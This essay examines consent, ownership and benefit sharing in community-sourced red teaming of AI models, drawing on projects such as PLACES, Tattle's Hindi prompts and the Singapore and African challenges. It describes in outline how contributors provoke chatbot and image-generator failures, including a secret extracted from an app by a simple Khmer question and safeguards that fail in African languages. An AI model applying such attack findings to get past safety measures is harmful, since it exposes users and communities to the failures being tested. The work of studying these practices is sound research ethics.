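# Consent, benefit sharing and data sovereignty in community-sourced AI red teaming

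## What community-sourced red teaming is and why it raises questions of consent

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or wrongly in order to find its failures. In community-sourced red teaming, organisers recruit people for what they know as speakers of a language, members of a culture, residents of a place or survivors of some kind of harm. These people write inputs that make a chatbot or an image generator fail, and they usually explain what went wrong. The organiser gathers the results into a dataset, which AI companies and researchers use to test or train their models. Contributors give their time, but they also describe what offends or endangers the people they live among. It is unclear whether they can consent to sharing this information without their community's agreement, and what they and their communities should get in return.

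Red teaming takes its name from military war games, in which a "red team" thought like the enemy and attacked its own side's plans. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace the method from there to computer security, where specialists simulate break-ins, and then to AI. Many of the practitioners they interviewed saw the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the turning point for AI red teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

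Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which generate text in reply to a user's input, or prompt. An adversarial prompt is one that someone wrote to provoke a failure. Even a polite question can be adversarial if it makes the model fail. A safety dataset is a collection of adversarial prompts, usually with the model's responses and labels for the kind of harm.

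Developers can do a good deal of red teaming with their own staff or with software that writes and refines attacks automatically, but neither works as well when finding a failure depends on local knowledge. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), automated tools still do worse than people when a test needs cultural and linguistic nuance, and human testers are particularly scarce for languages such as Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The specialists who build safety datasets are also a narrow group. All 22 whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a computer science background, and none had worked on LLM red teaming with an expert from another field. One of them, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States, so a stigma that matters mainly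 in Kampala had little chance of being included.

Community-sourced projects try to fill that gap. In a project by Google Research and Uganda's Makerere University, 155 experts in five African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025, *Amplify Initiative*). Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, followed Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation, as it brought together 23 people to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them.

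### What one record contains

Suppose people in an imaginary valley plant white broom only on graves. A contributor from the valley asks a chatbot, in the local language, what neighbours might bring to a house where a baby has just arrived. The chatbot recommends a pot of white broom for the windowsill beside the cradle. Only a reader from the valley would see that this puts a funeral offering next to a newborn, because anyone else would think it a kind suggestion.

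The record of this failure would have four parts: the prompt, the model's response, a harm label that the contributor picks from a fixed list (such as "cultural insult"), and the contributor's one- or two-sentence explanation of the broom and the graves. Without the explanation, an outsider could not tell that anything went wrong.

Real offences can be just as hard for outsiders to see. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, report that students who tested image generators objected to a picture of a cat's eye in Nigeria, because of a local association between cats and witchcraft, and to a man waving with his left hand in Ghana. A real record also has nearly the same parts as the invented one. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), an open competition, required entrants to submit each prompt in its original language and in English, along with the model's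 response and structured labels describing the attack.

Developers sometimes reuse only part of a record. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a filter that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. To train it, the developers took conversations from an earlier dataset by the AI company Anthropic and kept only the first human message of each. They then generated new responses and had their own red team label them. This was sensible for their purpose, but the same procedure would reduce the valley's record to an innocent question about presents for a baby, and a labeller who had never heard of the broom would mark almost any answer as safe.

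Some contributions never become a record. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that some groups in the Tattle workshops spent most of their time discussing reported hate crimes or stereotypes of particular groups, and that other contributors and Tattle's staff wrote prompts from those discussions in later sessions. The person who typed such a prompt is only one of several people who contributed to it, which makes it harder to say whose permission a later user would need.

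### Testing a model and training one

A developer can test a model by running the prompts through it and counting how often the responses are harmful. The developer can also use the records to train the model, which means adjusting its internal numbers so that it handles such prompts better. The developer may also train a separate filter to catch such prompts.

Testers have reason to keep their prompts secret, because a model trained on the exact questions in a test may do well on those and still fail on new ones, and its score then no longer measures safety. *AILuminate* (2025), from the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, is a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. It has 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps half of them confidential for official grading. Developers can request the other half for practice, and a tenth of that half is public under an open licence.

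This kind of secrecy protects contributors, even if nobody designed it to. Whoever holds the file can know who has used it and can leave a prompt out of the next round of tests. Training offers no similar protection, because a record's effect is spread across a very large set of numbers and mixed with the effects of everything else, so deleting the original file changes nothing in the model. The sure way to remove the record is to train again without it. A company is unlikely to do that for one contributor, and the product stays on the market in the meantime.

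Contributors may still have reason to want their data used for training, because testing only finds failures and training is one of the main ways to repair them. Many people take part because they want those repairs made. One contributor told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that it was unfair for the big platforms to get free access, but saw no real tension in it if the data even marginally helped women, queer people and trans people. Training may therefore be the use that does a community the most good, but it is also the hardest to undo, and a consent form that covers "research and evaluation" does not make clear whether training is included.

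In practice, queries collected for testing can also be used for training. In 2025, Rashid and colleagues presented the Amplify queries as material for evaluating models. In *Amplifying Global Voices*, Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2026) used an enlarged set of 10,044 queries from 213 experts to develop a safety classifier, a model that sorts safe queries from unsafe ones. Average accuracy at detecting culturally unsafe queries rose from 32% for Gemma, the Google model they started from, to 75%. This large gain is a good argument for training on such data, but training is a different purpose from testing. The 2025 paper listed data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the platform's planned offerings, so the experts may well have expected this use, depending on what the organisers told them before they started writing.

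Even a locked test can contribute to some training. MLCommons collected several systems' responses to its practice prompts, paid two companies to have people label them, and used the labelled responses to fine-tune the grading models for *AILuminate*. Some organisers promise from the start that the data will serve both testing and training. Zindi advertised its challenge as producing both a dataset that strengthens AI systems and a reusable benchmark.

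### How this material differs from survey answers or recorded speech

Researchers have long collected opinions and speech from communities, and they have rules for doing it. Red-teaming material strains those rules in four ways.

Community-sourced red teaming deliberately collects material that hurts a group, whereas a survey of shopping habits might embarrass a community only incidentally. Tattle's other dataset in Chandhiramowuli and colleagues' study lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each one is and what makes it offensive. The Amplify queries name particular ethnic groups together with stereotypes about them. Any harm from such material falls on everyone in the group, including people who never heard of the project. One contributor's consent does not obviously cover this group harm.

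People can also misuse it. A hostile stranger could learn which plant to send from the same explanation that lets a developer fix the broom failure. Organisers are aware of this problem. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, published their prompts but release the generated images only after reviewing who is requesting them.

Timing also affects price, because a failure is worth most to a developer while the model still fails. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, started from prompts by data collectors in Nigeria and dropped those that a current model, GPT-5.2, trivially refused. Under a rule like this, a contributor's work can be dropped because a model improved, even though the work and the custom behind it have not changed. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that no dataset can claim to be representative, because the field is "kind of a moving target".

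A prompt does not always lose its value. Developers can use an old one to check that a repaired failure has not come back. Abusive language also changes constantly, so a slur list needs regular updating, and developers may have to return to the same community. But a contributor's bargaining position on any single prompt is probably strongest just before handing it over, and a promised share of later income may turn out to be worth little. The community's exposure does not shrink as fast as the prompt's value, because people in the valley go on planting white broom on graves even if a developer loses interest in it within a year.

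Finally, the material draws on knowledge that people hold in common. No contributor invented the rule about the broom. The experts in the Amplify project likewise wrote about a healing dance in Malawi, customs for widows, and beliefs about disability, none of which was theirs alone. By contrast, a survey respondent gives a personal opinion and can decide individually whether to share it.

The complaint about using a community's knowledge without its consent cannot rest only on the fact that the knowledge is shared. Novelists and journalists routinely use the customs of their home towns without asking anyone, and every recorded sentence draws on a language that belongs to all its speakers. In red teaming, an organiser collects the knowledge systematically, selects it because it hurts, and passes it to companies that build products with it. This combination makes red teaming considerably different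 from journalism, though the difference is one of degree.

### The parties and the four questions

Five parties have a stake in a record. The contributor writes or labels it. The community is the wider group whose language, customs or injuries it describes, and most of its members took no part. The organiser recruits the contributors, sets the terms and holds the data first. The developer builds the models that the data are used to test or train. The later user obtains the dataset from then on and may have no contact with anyone who made it.

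One organisation can play several of these roles. Google Research helped to organise Amplify, and Google also develops Gemma, the model behind the classifier. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) later used a subset of Amplify's English queries as seeds for generative models, which produced safety policies and artificial conversations. Such a product contains contributors' knowledge even if none of their words appear in it. This secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the original one, is common in the field. Ten of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study worked with existing datasets to build new attacks, train or fine-tune models, or support evaluation.

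Answering one of the four questions that follow does not settle the others, since a contributor can sign a clear form, receive good pay, and still have no say when a new company asks for the data.

- Who agreed? A contributor can agree to write prompts for a test. It is less clear that this covers training, or a later user whom nobody had thought of at the time, and less clear still that one person can agree on behalf of a valley.
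- Who owns the record? MLCommons told the main suppliers of prompts for *AILuminate* that it would own all prompts and the accompanying labels. Tattle has left the matter open, and is still asking what rights contributors have over their work and whether they may revoke it.
- Who gains? The developer gets a better product and the organiser gets a dataset, perhaps a publication. The community may get a safer model, if the developer fixes the failure and if people there use the model at all. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe Tattle wondering whether platforms should pay for the slur list, and whether contributors should then receive something like royalties.
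- Who decides? Somebody has to choose the licence, approve or refuse new users, and keep the dataset up to date. Most of the contributors to Tattle's projects thought that dealings with platforms lay outside their expertise and were for Tattle to settle. One pressed for more independence and control. Many had more urgent things to worry about, including physical violence, so an organiser that wants to share these decisions cannot assume that contributors will have the time or the wish to make them.

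## How communities are recruited and what their prompts reveal

Organisers recruit contributors through universities, open competitions, networks of activists and experts, and governments. The route largely determines who takes part, but it has much less effect on who decides what counts as harm, because organisers usually keep that decision.

### Who gets recruited

Rastogi and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several other institutions, collected the image-generator dataset PLACES through contracts with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (in the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab). They deliberately avoided capitals and major metropolises. Each university was to supply up to 200 students, up to 15 faculty supervisors and 5,000 prompts in twelve weeks. The students attended workshops on AI safety and then brainstormed prompts based on local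 metaphors and symbols. They typed each prompt into a web page and saw 12 images from several generators, with the model names hidden. They then submitted any harmful image, with labels for the kind of harm, the method of attack and the group it targeted.

The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge relied on prizes instead. Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, ran it for a month in spring 2026 with support from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team of up to four, so entrants did not have to belong to the communities whose languages they used. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes the results.

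MLCommons chose Tattle from more than 20 applicants to write Hindi prompts, and Tattle recruited experts through its own contacts. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes six online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes each. The experts included journalists, social workers, fact-checkers and psychologists. Most had worked with Tattle before, and some of the rest were recommended by another expert. Tattle acknowledges that its choice of experts slanted the prompts. An "overwhelming number" drew on prejudice against minorities, which reflected the group's background in work on gender-based abuse. Contributors still wanted more trans and queer people in any future round.

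The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked through official partners: Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, and an institute in each of nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came to Singapore in November 2024, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. The next edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), involved 14 countries and focused on data leaks instead of cultural bias.

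Samiksha, an Indian project, is relevant here because civil-society groups shaped the health questions its contributors wrote. These were ordinary questions, not attempts to make a chatbot fail, so the project is not red teaming in the strict sense. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which Microsoft Research India ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, a company that employs data workers across India. The team interviewed five groups that work on health, then had data workers write questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

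| Project | Contributors | What they produced | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACES | 524 students at four universities | 26,139 prompt-image pairs | Faculty supervisors |
| African challenge | 320 competitors | Over 42,000 attacks, of which 4,216 survived | Language models |
| Tattle's Hindi prompts | 24 experts | About 2,000 prompts | Tattle's staff |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 54 experts | 2,209 flagged replies, of which 1,335 survived | Trained annotators |
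| Singapore 2026 | Over 80 participants | Solutions to seven puzzles | Nobody needed to: a solution was a hidden code |
| Samiksha pilot | Five civil-society groups, 15 data workers | 1,590 health questions | Karya's coordinators |

The figure of 524 students is probably too low, because a processing error stripped the submitter's identity from 58% of the Karnataka records.

All of these routes favour educated people. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their students were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. They add that running the sessions in English may have pushed students towards English and an academic view of the task. In the Samiksha pilot, 14 of the 15 data workers had studied at a university and none was older than 36. The people who know most about a valley's graves are probably not engineering students, and none of these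 projects had an obvious way to reach them.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The African challenge gave contributors the least say. Entrants had to assign each attack to a risk category from Zindi's list and could lose marks for choosing the wrong one. Someone who found a failure that fitted no category had little reason to submit it.

PLACES also started from a fixed list, which covered violence, sexual content, stereotypes and hate. But the organisers told students that the workshop definitions were narrow and that they could broaden them, and the form had an "Other" option with space for a comment. The research team still steered the work by reviewing prompts every week and circulating monthly examples of what it wanted more of, such as prompts about a particular market or a particular teacher's house, and what it was tired of, such as questions about national flowers.

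In Tattle's project, the experts changed the definition of an unsafe response. Tattle had picked hate as the first subject because it had experience there, and the experts chose sex-related crimes as the second by voting on five options. MLCommons' standard said that a response giving facts about a crime was not unsafe, so a chatbot that named the victim of a sex crime could have passed. The experts objected that in India it is illegal to identify such a victim or to reveal the sex of a foetus, and that large numbers of people had gone online to find out who the victims of notorious rapes were. Tattle therefore added prompts that ask for facts.

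The experts had less success with the rest of the framework. MLCommons wanted each prompt to fit one of three types of user, who differed mainly in skill and malice, but the experts found it more natural to think as victims or perpetrators. Some also noticed that chatbots answered questions about self-harm or domestic violence by recommending services in other countries, which counts as a safe answer but is useless to someone in India.

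The Singapore organisers began with nine kinds of bias, taken largely from an American benchmark, and asked the experts for local examples. Each country's experts then voted for the three that worried them most. India's experts put caste first, though it was not on the list. South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's chose age, but they meant prejudice against the young, while the usual Western complaint is about prejudice against the old. IMDA and Humane Intelligence then merged the votes into four shared categories, plus a fifth for "unique challenges". This was a reasonable way to compare nine countries, but it put India's first concern in the leftover category, together with South Korea's concern about appearance and Vietnam's about age.

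Something similar happened in the Samiksha pilot, where civil-society groups gave detailed advice on what a good answer looks like. One said that if a woman's family opposes her training, a chatbot should take the family into account rather than simply tell her to ignore them. Others wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details before answering. Hamna and colleagues condensed this advice into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. These are sensible, but almost any team could have written them without interviewing anyone, and it is hard to see where a scorer would record that a reply had ignored the family. The groups had more influence on the topics. The researchers drew 15 themes from the groups' interviews and merged them into eight, including maternal health and care of the elderly.

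Several of the groups told the researchers that they could not speak for users and could only report what had worked for them. This matters for consent as well as design, because an organiser may be tempted to treat a charity that cooperates as if it spoke for a community.

Examples can also shape what contributors ask about. In the Samiksha pilot, a sample question about snake bites led several workers to ask about rat bites. Another, about why pregnant women should avoid mango and jackfruit, led to a question about papaya. Hamna and colleagues plan to use broader examples in future.

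The 2026 Singapore challenge needed no such debate because participants tried to extract hidden codes from simulated apps, and whether an app has revealed its code does not depend on anyone's culture. The organisers needed people who could write Khmer or Lao, but did not have to learn what offends speakers of those languages. Outsiders learn nothing about the speakers from a leaked code, so this kind of exercise carries much less risk of group harm than the 2024 one.

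### What the prompts revealed

Rastogi and colleagues read what students wrote under "Other" and found harms that their form had not listed. This analysis covers three of the four places. They left out Nigeria because students there had commented on only 0.3% of their submissions, compared with 15% to 21.5% elsewhere.

Many of the comments concerned religious rules. Students objected to pictures of people entering a temple in sandals and of a worshipper making the wrong offering to the god Ganesh. Others pointed to breaches of law or manners, such as peacocks kept as pets in India, or an Indian child greeting an elder with a handshake when the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. Some objected to pictures of broken taboos or omens, including Ga fishermen out fishing on a Tuesday in Ghana and a monitor lizard inside a house in Karnataka.

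The most common failure was erasure, in which a generator replaced something local with something generic or Western. The goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument she traditionally holds. Performers of Yakshagana, a theatre form from Karnataka, lost their distinctive costumes and make-up and looked like classical dancers. One student asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, and got a white man operating on a sheep.

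These examples fall into two groups that need different fixes. The sheep and the guitar are plain errors, and a developer who hears of them knows what to fix. In other cases the generator drew what the user had asked for and the result offended someone. It is unclear whether a generator should refuse to draw a broken mirror because some people in Punjab consider one unlucky, and a novelist might well want a picture of fishermen breaking the Tuesday rule. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model ought to do in such cases. A developer can learn from a contributor's report that an image offends someone, but somebody still has to choose the remedy, and the people who reported the problem have an obvious interest in that choice.

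The Singapore experts tested for bias in everyday use and were told to write as ordinary users, not attackers. One asked for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The text looks offensive only to a reader who knows the names and the local stereotypes associated with them. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the successful attempts needed only one prompt. The scoring may have inflated this figure, because it gave three points for success with one prompt and one point for success with three.

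The African challenge produced more familiar risk categories, much like those a benchmark written in California might have. The largest in the final set were harmful instructions (14.5%), illegal activity (13.0%), misinformation and cybersecurity (9.3% each), and unsafe medical advice (7.7%). The most common attack techniques, such as role play, were also general ones. These figures mostly support the conclusion that models' ordinary safeguards can fail when people write in African languages. That is important, but it is different from the culturally specific risk that GSMA presents the results as evidence of. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for 69% of the set, so there is much less evidence for a language like Akan (3.2%).

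The same weakness appeared in the 2026 Singapore challenge. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret out of an app in English, then got it at once with a simple question in Khmer. This is a single case, and IMDA presents its results as initial observations.

Samiksha's questions showed that health problems are rarely only medical. One was what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Another was whether papaya leaves help against dengue. A chatbot could give a medically correct answer to either and still be of little use to someone who has to live with the older women in the family.

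### Do local contributors find what a general crowd misses?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* states that people can tell that a chatbot's answer is off because they know their language and history better than the laboratories do. The case for recruiting locally rests on this claim. PLACES allows a rough test of it because its organisers copied the web page of Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge, open to people anywhere, in which 104 volunteers submitted 3,025 prompt-image pairs. An estimated 57% of Nibbler's participants came from North America, 20% from Asia and 13% from Europe.

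The most direct comparison shows that a general crowd does not ignore culture. Rastogi and colleagues found at least one term tied to a particular culture in 74% of prompts from Nibbler, which used a general crowd, but in only 58% of those from PLACES. Nibbler's volunteers also mixed languages within a sentence more often (in 42.2% of prompts, against 20% in PLACES).

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 74%. The count gives the same weight to a famous European painting and a Ghanaian funeral custom. Nibbler's references leaned towards art, while those in PLACES covered more of everyday life, including food, places, rituals, social relations and law. One prolific volunteer wrote much of what set Nibbler apart from PLACES, so the percentage may partly reflect that person's interests.

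Other results favour the local contributors. When the researchers mapped the prompts by similarity of meaning, violence and sexual content appeared everywhere, but some clusters came almost entirely from Ghana, Nigeria or Karnataka. The four regional sets each contained between 25 and 55 languages, compared with 21 for Nibbler, but each also had about twice as many distinct prompts, and larger collections usually contain more languages. Only 83 prompts appeared in both datasets, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because people who type freely seldom write the same sentence.

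The bigger difficulty is that the two groups differed in coaching as well as location. The students had workshops, supervisors, and weekly feedback with instructions to draw on their surroundings and avoid well-worn subjects, while Nibbler's volunteers worked unsupervised. The comparison with Nibbler therefore cannot separate the effect of local knowledge from the effect of coaching. That would require coaching a group of outsiders in the same way or leaving a group of locals uncoached.

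Still, the students' comments are hard to explain by coaching alone. Feedback on prompt-writing would not teach a volunteer in Ohio to expect a child to touch an elder's feet. Nibbler's participants had already reported one religious harm, forbidden food, but religious food rules are among the best known to outsiders. A modest form of the claim seems right, which is that local people find obscure cultural failures as well as the well-known ones a general crowd finds, and can explain what is wrong with them.

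Tattle's experience supports this. MLCommons showed it Hindi prompts from another supplier, and Tattle found that the ones about hate read like translations from American English, in stiffly formal Hindi. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. In Tattle's own hate prompts, the most common target categories were religion, women, sexual and gender minorities, and caste. Tattle was not a neutral judge, since it was assessing a rival's work, but it did find the same supplier's prompts on sex-related crimes more relevant.

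Recruiting local people does not guarantee that their prompts will contain local knowledge. One PLACES student, in India or Ghana, reported a picture of someone chewing gum in Singapore as a violation of local law, which a tourist would also know about. In Tattle's workshops, some little-known forms of caste-based sexual violence came up only after long discussion, because nobody had thought of using them in a prompt. An organiser who recruits the right people but gives them only a form and a deadline may never hear about such things.

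### Who judges the submissions

Judging matters as much as recruitment, because judges can reject the very material contributors were recruited to supply. The African challenge kept about one attack in ten. The organisers first checked the format, languages and target models, and removed near-duplicates. Several language models then scored each remaining attack on a 20-point scale, and the attack also had to work repeatedly under controlled conditions. GSMA does not say how many attacks were removed at each stage, so many of the rejected attacks may have been near-duplicates. Of the 320 participants, 307 had at least one attack in the final set.

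The scoring rules may explain why the results look so general. GSMA lists cultural specificity among the things the models scored, but it was not among the six criteria that Zindi published for entrants. One of the six was whether the model's response supports the claim of harm by itself, "not just the notes". This is a sensible guard against exaggeration, but it puts entries at a disadvantage when they report a failure that only a local person can see, such as the white broom beside the cradle.

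Models may also judge answers differently from local people. In the Samiksha pilot, Hamna and colleagues had two models and a group of native speakers rate the same chatbot answers. The models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people marked answers down for missing information, subtle errors and clumsy language that the models did not penalise. This suggests that adding more model judges, as the African challenge did, reduces the effect of each model's quirks but does not correct the errors they share.

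The evidence is limited because the Samiksha judges rated the quality of health answers, not attacks, and gave nearly everything high marks, which tends to push correlations down. People and models did agree on which of the three chatbots was worst. One judge, GPT-4o, is also old by now, and current models may do considerably better. An organiser could check current models' judgments cheaply by asking local people to re-score a few hundred attacks, including some that the models had rejected.

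Human judgments can also be hard to compare across languages. In the Singapore challenge, annotators upheld 67.2% of experts' flags on replies in regional languages but only 49.2% of those on replies in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the experts' language skills and other factors may have affected the result. One such factor is that an annotator from each country scored the replies in regional languages, while staff affiliated with IMDA scored those in English. Part of the gap could arise because annotators who share an expert's nationality recognise insults that a Singaporean official would miss, or because they accept flags more readily.

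Half of the responses that experts flagged in English were rejected. Some of these rejections were surely right. IMDA describes a prompt about a man from the Indian state of Bihar who was looking for a partner. The model suggested cities in Bihar, and an expert flagged this as bias, although many Indians do look for a partner from their own region. Annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in such cases, and some would have preferred a sliding scale.

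In PLACES, faculty supervisors checked every submission and its labels. Their local knowledge was an advantage, but each university had agreed to deliver 5,000 prompts, which may have made them lenient. A language model then helped Rastogi and colleagues sort the students' comments into themes. They confirmed the themes it found but cannot tell whether it missed others, and they worry that any missed themes would be non-Western.

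Tattle's staff reviewed all the Hindi prompts, because there was no time or money for the experts to review one another's. The experts wrote 852 of the roughly 2,000 prompts in full, and staff produced most of the others, with some help from a language model. A buyer who hears that experts "created" the dataset might reasonably assume that they wrote most or all of the prompts.

### What happens after the handover

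Contributors had little formal say over their work after handing it over. The PLACES research team decides who may see the images. The African challenge's rules provide for open sharing of the challenge data and give entrants no vote on its later use. Tattle asked its experts what they hoped would happen to the prompts, and one wanted a licence, even a commercial one, with credit for the contributors, but this wish was not binding on anyone.

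Participants in the Singapore exercise had some influence on how the organisers interpreted the results. They gave feedback on the themes analysts found in the regional-language data, and the Korean team explained which kinds of scenario had worked. But IMDA decided to build benchmarks from the data, and had designed the scoring for that purpose.

Samiksha's organisers, Hamna and colleagues, plan to pay the civil-society groups in future, have them review topics and scoring rules before work begins, and keep consulting them. This would give the groups a valuable continuing role in designing new rounds, but it would not give them control over questions that people have already written. Microsoft says the project has since grown to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages.

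The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show more clearly what later users do with such data. The researchers found their 22 practitioners mainly through public red-teaming datasets and papers. Ten reused existing data, and the other twelve had made their own. Only three worked in industry, so the study mostly describes academic habits.

Practitioners reused a dataset because little else existed, or because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. They usually adopted its definition of harm too. Those who built datasets from scratch typically picked their categories from a published list. Once a definition is in a popular dataset, it tends to spread, and few of the people interviewed had ever questioned one. A community therefore has a strong reason to care about the categories at the start, because it probably won't get a second chance to influence them.

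Later users do edit the prompts they take, but according to their own judgment. One practitioner sampled mostly requests for help with illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with the labels. A third, who worked abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law in his home country was different. Eight practitioners used some human evaluation, but most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators.

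Some also screened existing data with automatic classifiers and kept only what the classifiers marked as harmful. Rastogi and colleagues ran the PLACES images through ShieldGemma 2, a classifier for violent, sexual and dangerous content, and it labelled 55.5% of them safe, including about half of those that students had filed under "Other". A later user who screened the dataset this way would discard more than half of the images, and the students would have no way of knowing.

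## Consent from individual contributors

Researchers usually regard consent as valid if the person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees without undue pressure and can later change their mind. A red-teaming project can meet these conditions fairly easily for an afternoon of writing prompts, but much less easily for the prompts, which the organiser may keep for years and pass to users nobody has yet foreseen.

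Rastogi and colleagues say little about students' consent in their published account of the PLACES image-generator project. When they explain how they warned students about distressing images, they mention "advice and consent taken from the university and faculty supervisors". They also report that an internal review team approved the partnerships, but they describe no consent form for students and no review by an ethics board. Each university could adapt the project, so students may well have signed something locally. But the only consent they report came from the institutions and their staff, and a university cannot consent on behalf of an adult student.

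### Information and understanding

Before agreeing to write prompts, a contributor would need to know at least:

- whether developers will use the prompts to test models, to train them, or both
- whether the organiser will publish the prompts and explanations
- whether companies may use them in commercial products
- which models the contributor will be testing, and who makes them
- what disturbing content is likely to appear, and what help is available
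- who will see the raw data, and whether contributors will be named
- how to withdraw, by what date, and what withdrawal cannot undo

Organisers sometimes have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Hiding the models' names from the PLACES students, for example, probably made their judgments fairer. But three of the seven models were Google's, and a student might reasonably want to know whose products the work will improve. An organiser can name the companies at the start and still hide which image came from which model. Zindi gave entrants in the African challenge a list of the target models for each language.

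A warning about disturbing content also has to cover content that contributors did not ask for. In PLACES, the generators sometimes added violence or sex to harmless prompts. One student described a girl whose eyes were red from crying and got a picture of a girl with blood running from her eyes.

Contributors need more than a consent form to understand what they are agreeing to. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example in its study of South Koreans who tested chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. The recruitment notice warned that the study might involve offensive content about applicants' education. At the start of the session, the researchers explained the consent form aloud, and only people who reaffirmed their consent continued. The PLACES workshops showed students an example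 image for each type of harm, which conveys more than the words "potentially distressing", although the use of English may have made the finer points harder for some students to understand.

Organisers can be clearer with contributors about data that will stay in one place. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, told participants that only a small number of researchers would see the raw data and that the team would keep the data for three years after publication. The organiser of a safety dataset can rarely promise anything so definite, because the dataset is meant for others to use. But the organiser can still tell contributors plainly about the consequences, for instance that a company may build their prompts into a product and that the prompts may then be impossible to remove.

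### Asking once, asking broadly and asking again

One-off consent covers the uses the organiser describes at the start. Broad consent covers a class of future uses, such as "AI safety research", and a committee usually decides whether a new use belongs to it. Dynamic consent is ongoing. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data for civic AI, describes one version in which participants use a dashboard to choose what they share and for which purposes, see how others use their data, and change their minds.

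Suppose an organiser collects prompts for testing and a developer later wants to train a safety filter on them, much as happened with the Amplify queries. If contributors gave one-off consent to testing only, the organiser has to ask them for new consent. If they gave broad consent to safety research, the organiser can probably go ahead. Under dynamic consent, the organiser would ask each contributor and leave out the prompts of those who refused.

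Dynamic consent looks like the best fit for data whose uses keep changing. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) argues that one-time consent for health data cannot accommodate new users and purposes. But dynamic consent requires someone to be able to find the contributors. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), companies that deploy a model often have no access to the original training data, so they struggle to trace the people behind it and ask for consent again. Dynamic consent therefore works only while one organisation holds both the contact list and the dataset. Once the dataset is public under an open licence, later users do not need to ask anyone for permission.

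Repeated requests also take up contributors' time, and many will not answer. If the organiser treats silence as refusal, the dataset shrinks with every new use, but if it treats silence as agreement, the new request achieves little. Some contributors may prefer to be asked once, particularly those who want as many failures repaired as possible, or who have more urgent worries, as many of Tattle's contributors did. A reasonable compromise would be to ask at the start for separate consent to testing, training, publication and commercial use, and to ask again only for uses outside those four.

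### Freedom to refuse

Rastogi and colleagues told students before recruitment, and again when data collection began, that they could drop out at any time without consequences. This was a proper safeguard, but the setting weakened it. Faculty members supervised the students, gave them daily feedback and checked their submissions. The two Indian universities used a fixed group of students with weekly quotas, and every university had its own contract to fulfil. A student who wanted to stop might have had to tell a lecturer who needed their prompts to fulfil the contract and would later mark their exam or write them a reference.

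There is no evidence that anyone felt forced to take part, and many students may have enjoyed it. But a student cannot easily check a promise that leaving has no consequences. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) handled this better in *HABIT*, for which they filmed about ten people working beside a robot. They gave participants a written guarantee that refusal would not affect their employment evaluations, and access to an ethics reviewer outside their reporting line. A university could have someone from another department take students' consent and handle withdrawals, and could keep lecturers from supervising students whose work they grade. Weekly quotas would still make it hard for students to leave unnoticed.

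Asking each student for consent need not take much work. The 42 main contributors to *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, were mostly students. All the student contributors gave explicit consent, could withdraw at any time and chose whether to be named. Four of the 42 chose not to be named. The project needed no ethics review under its institution's rules, partly because it involved no sensitive personal data and no research on the participants. That reasoning would be much weaker for a project in which students spend weeks prompting a model to produce hateful images.

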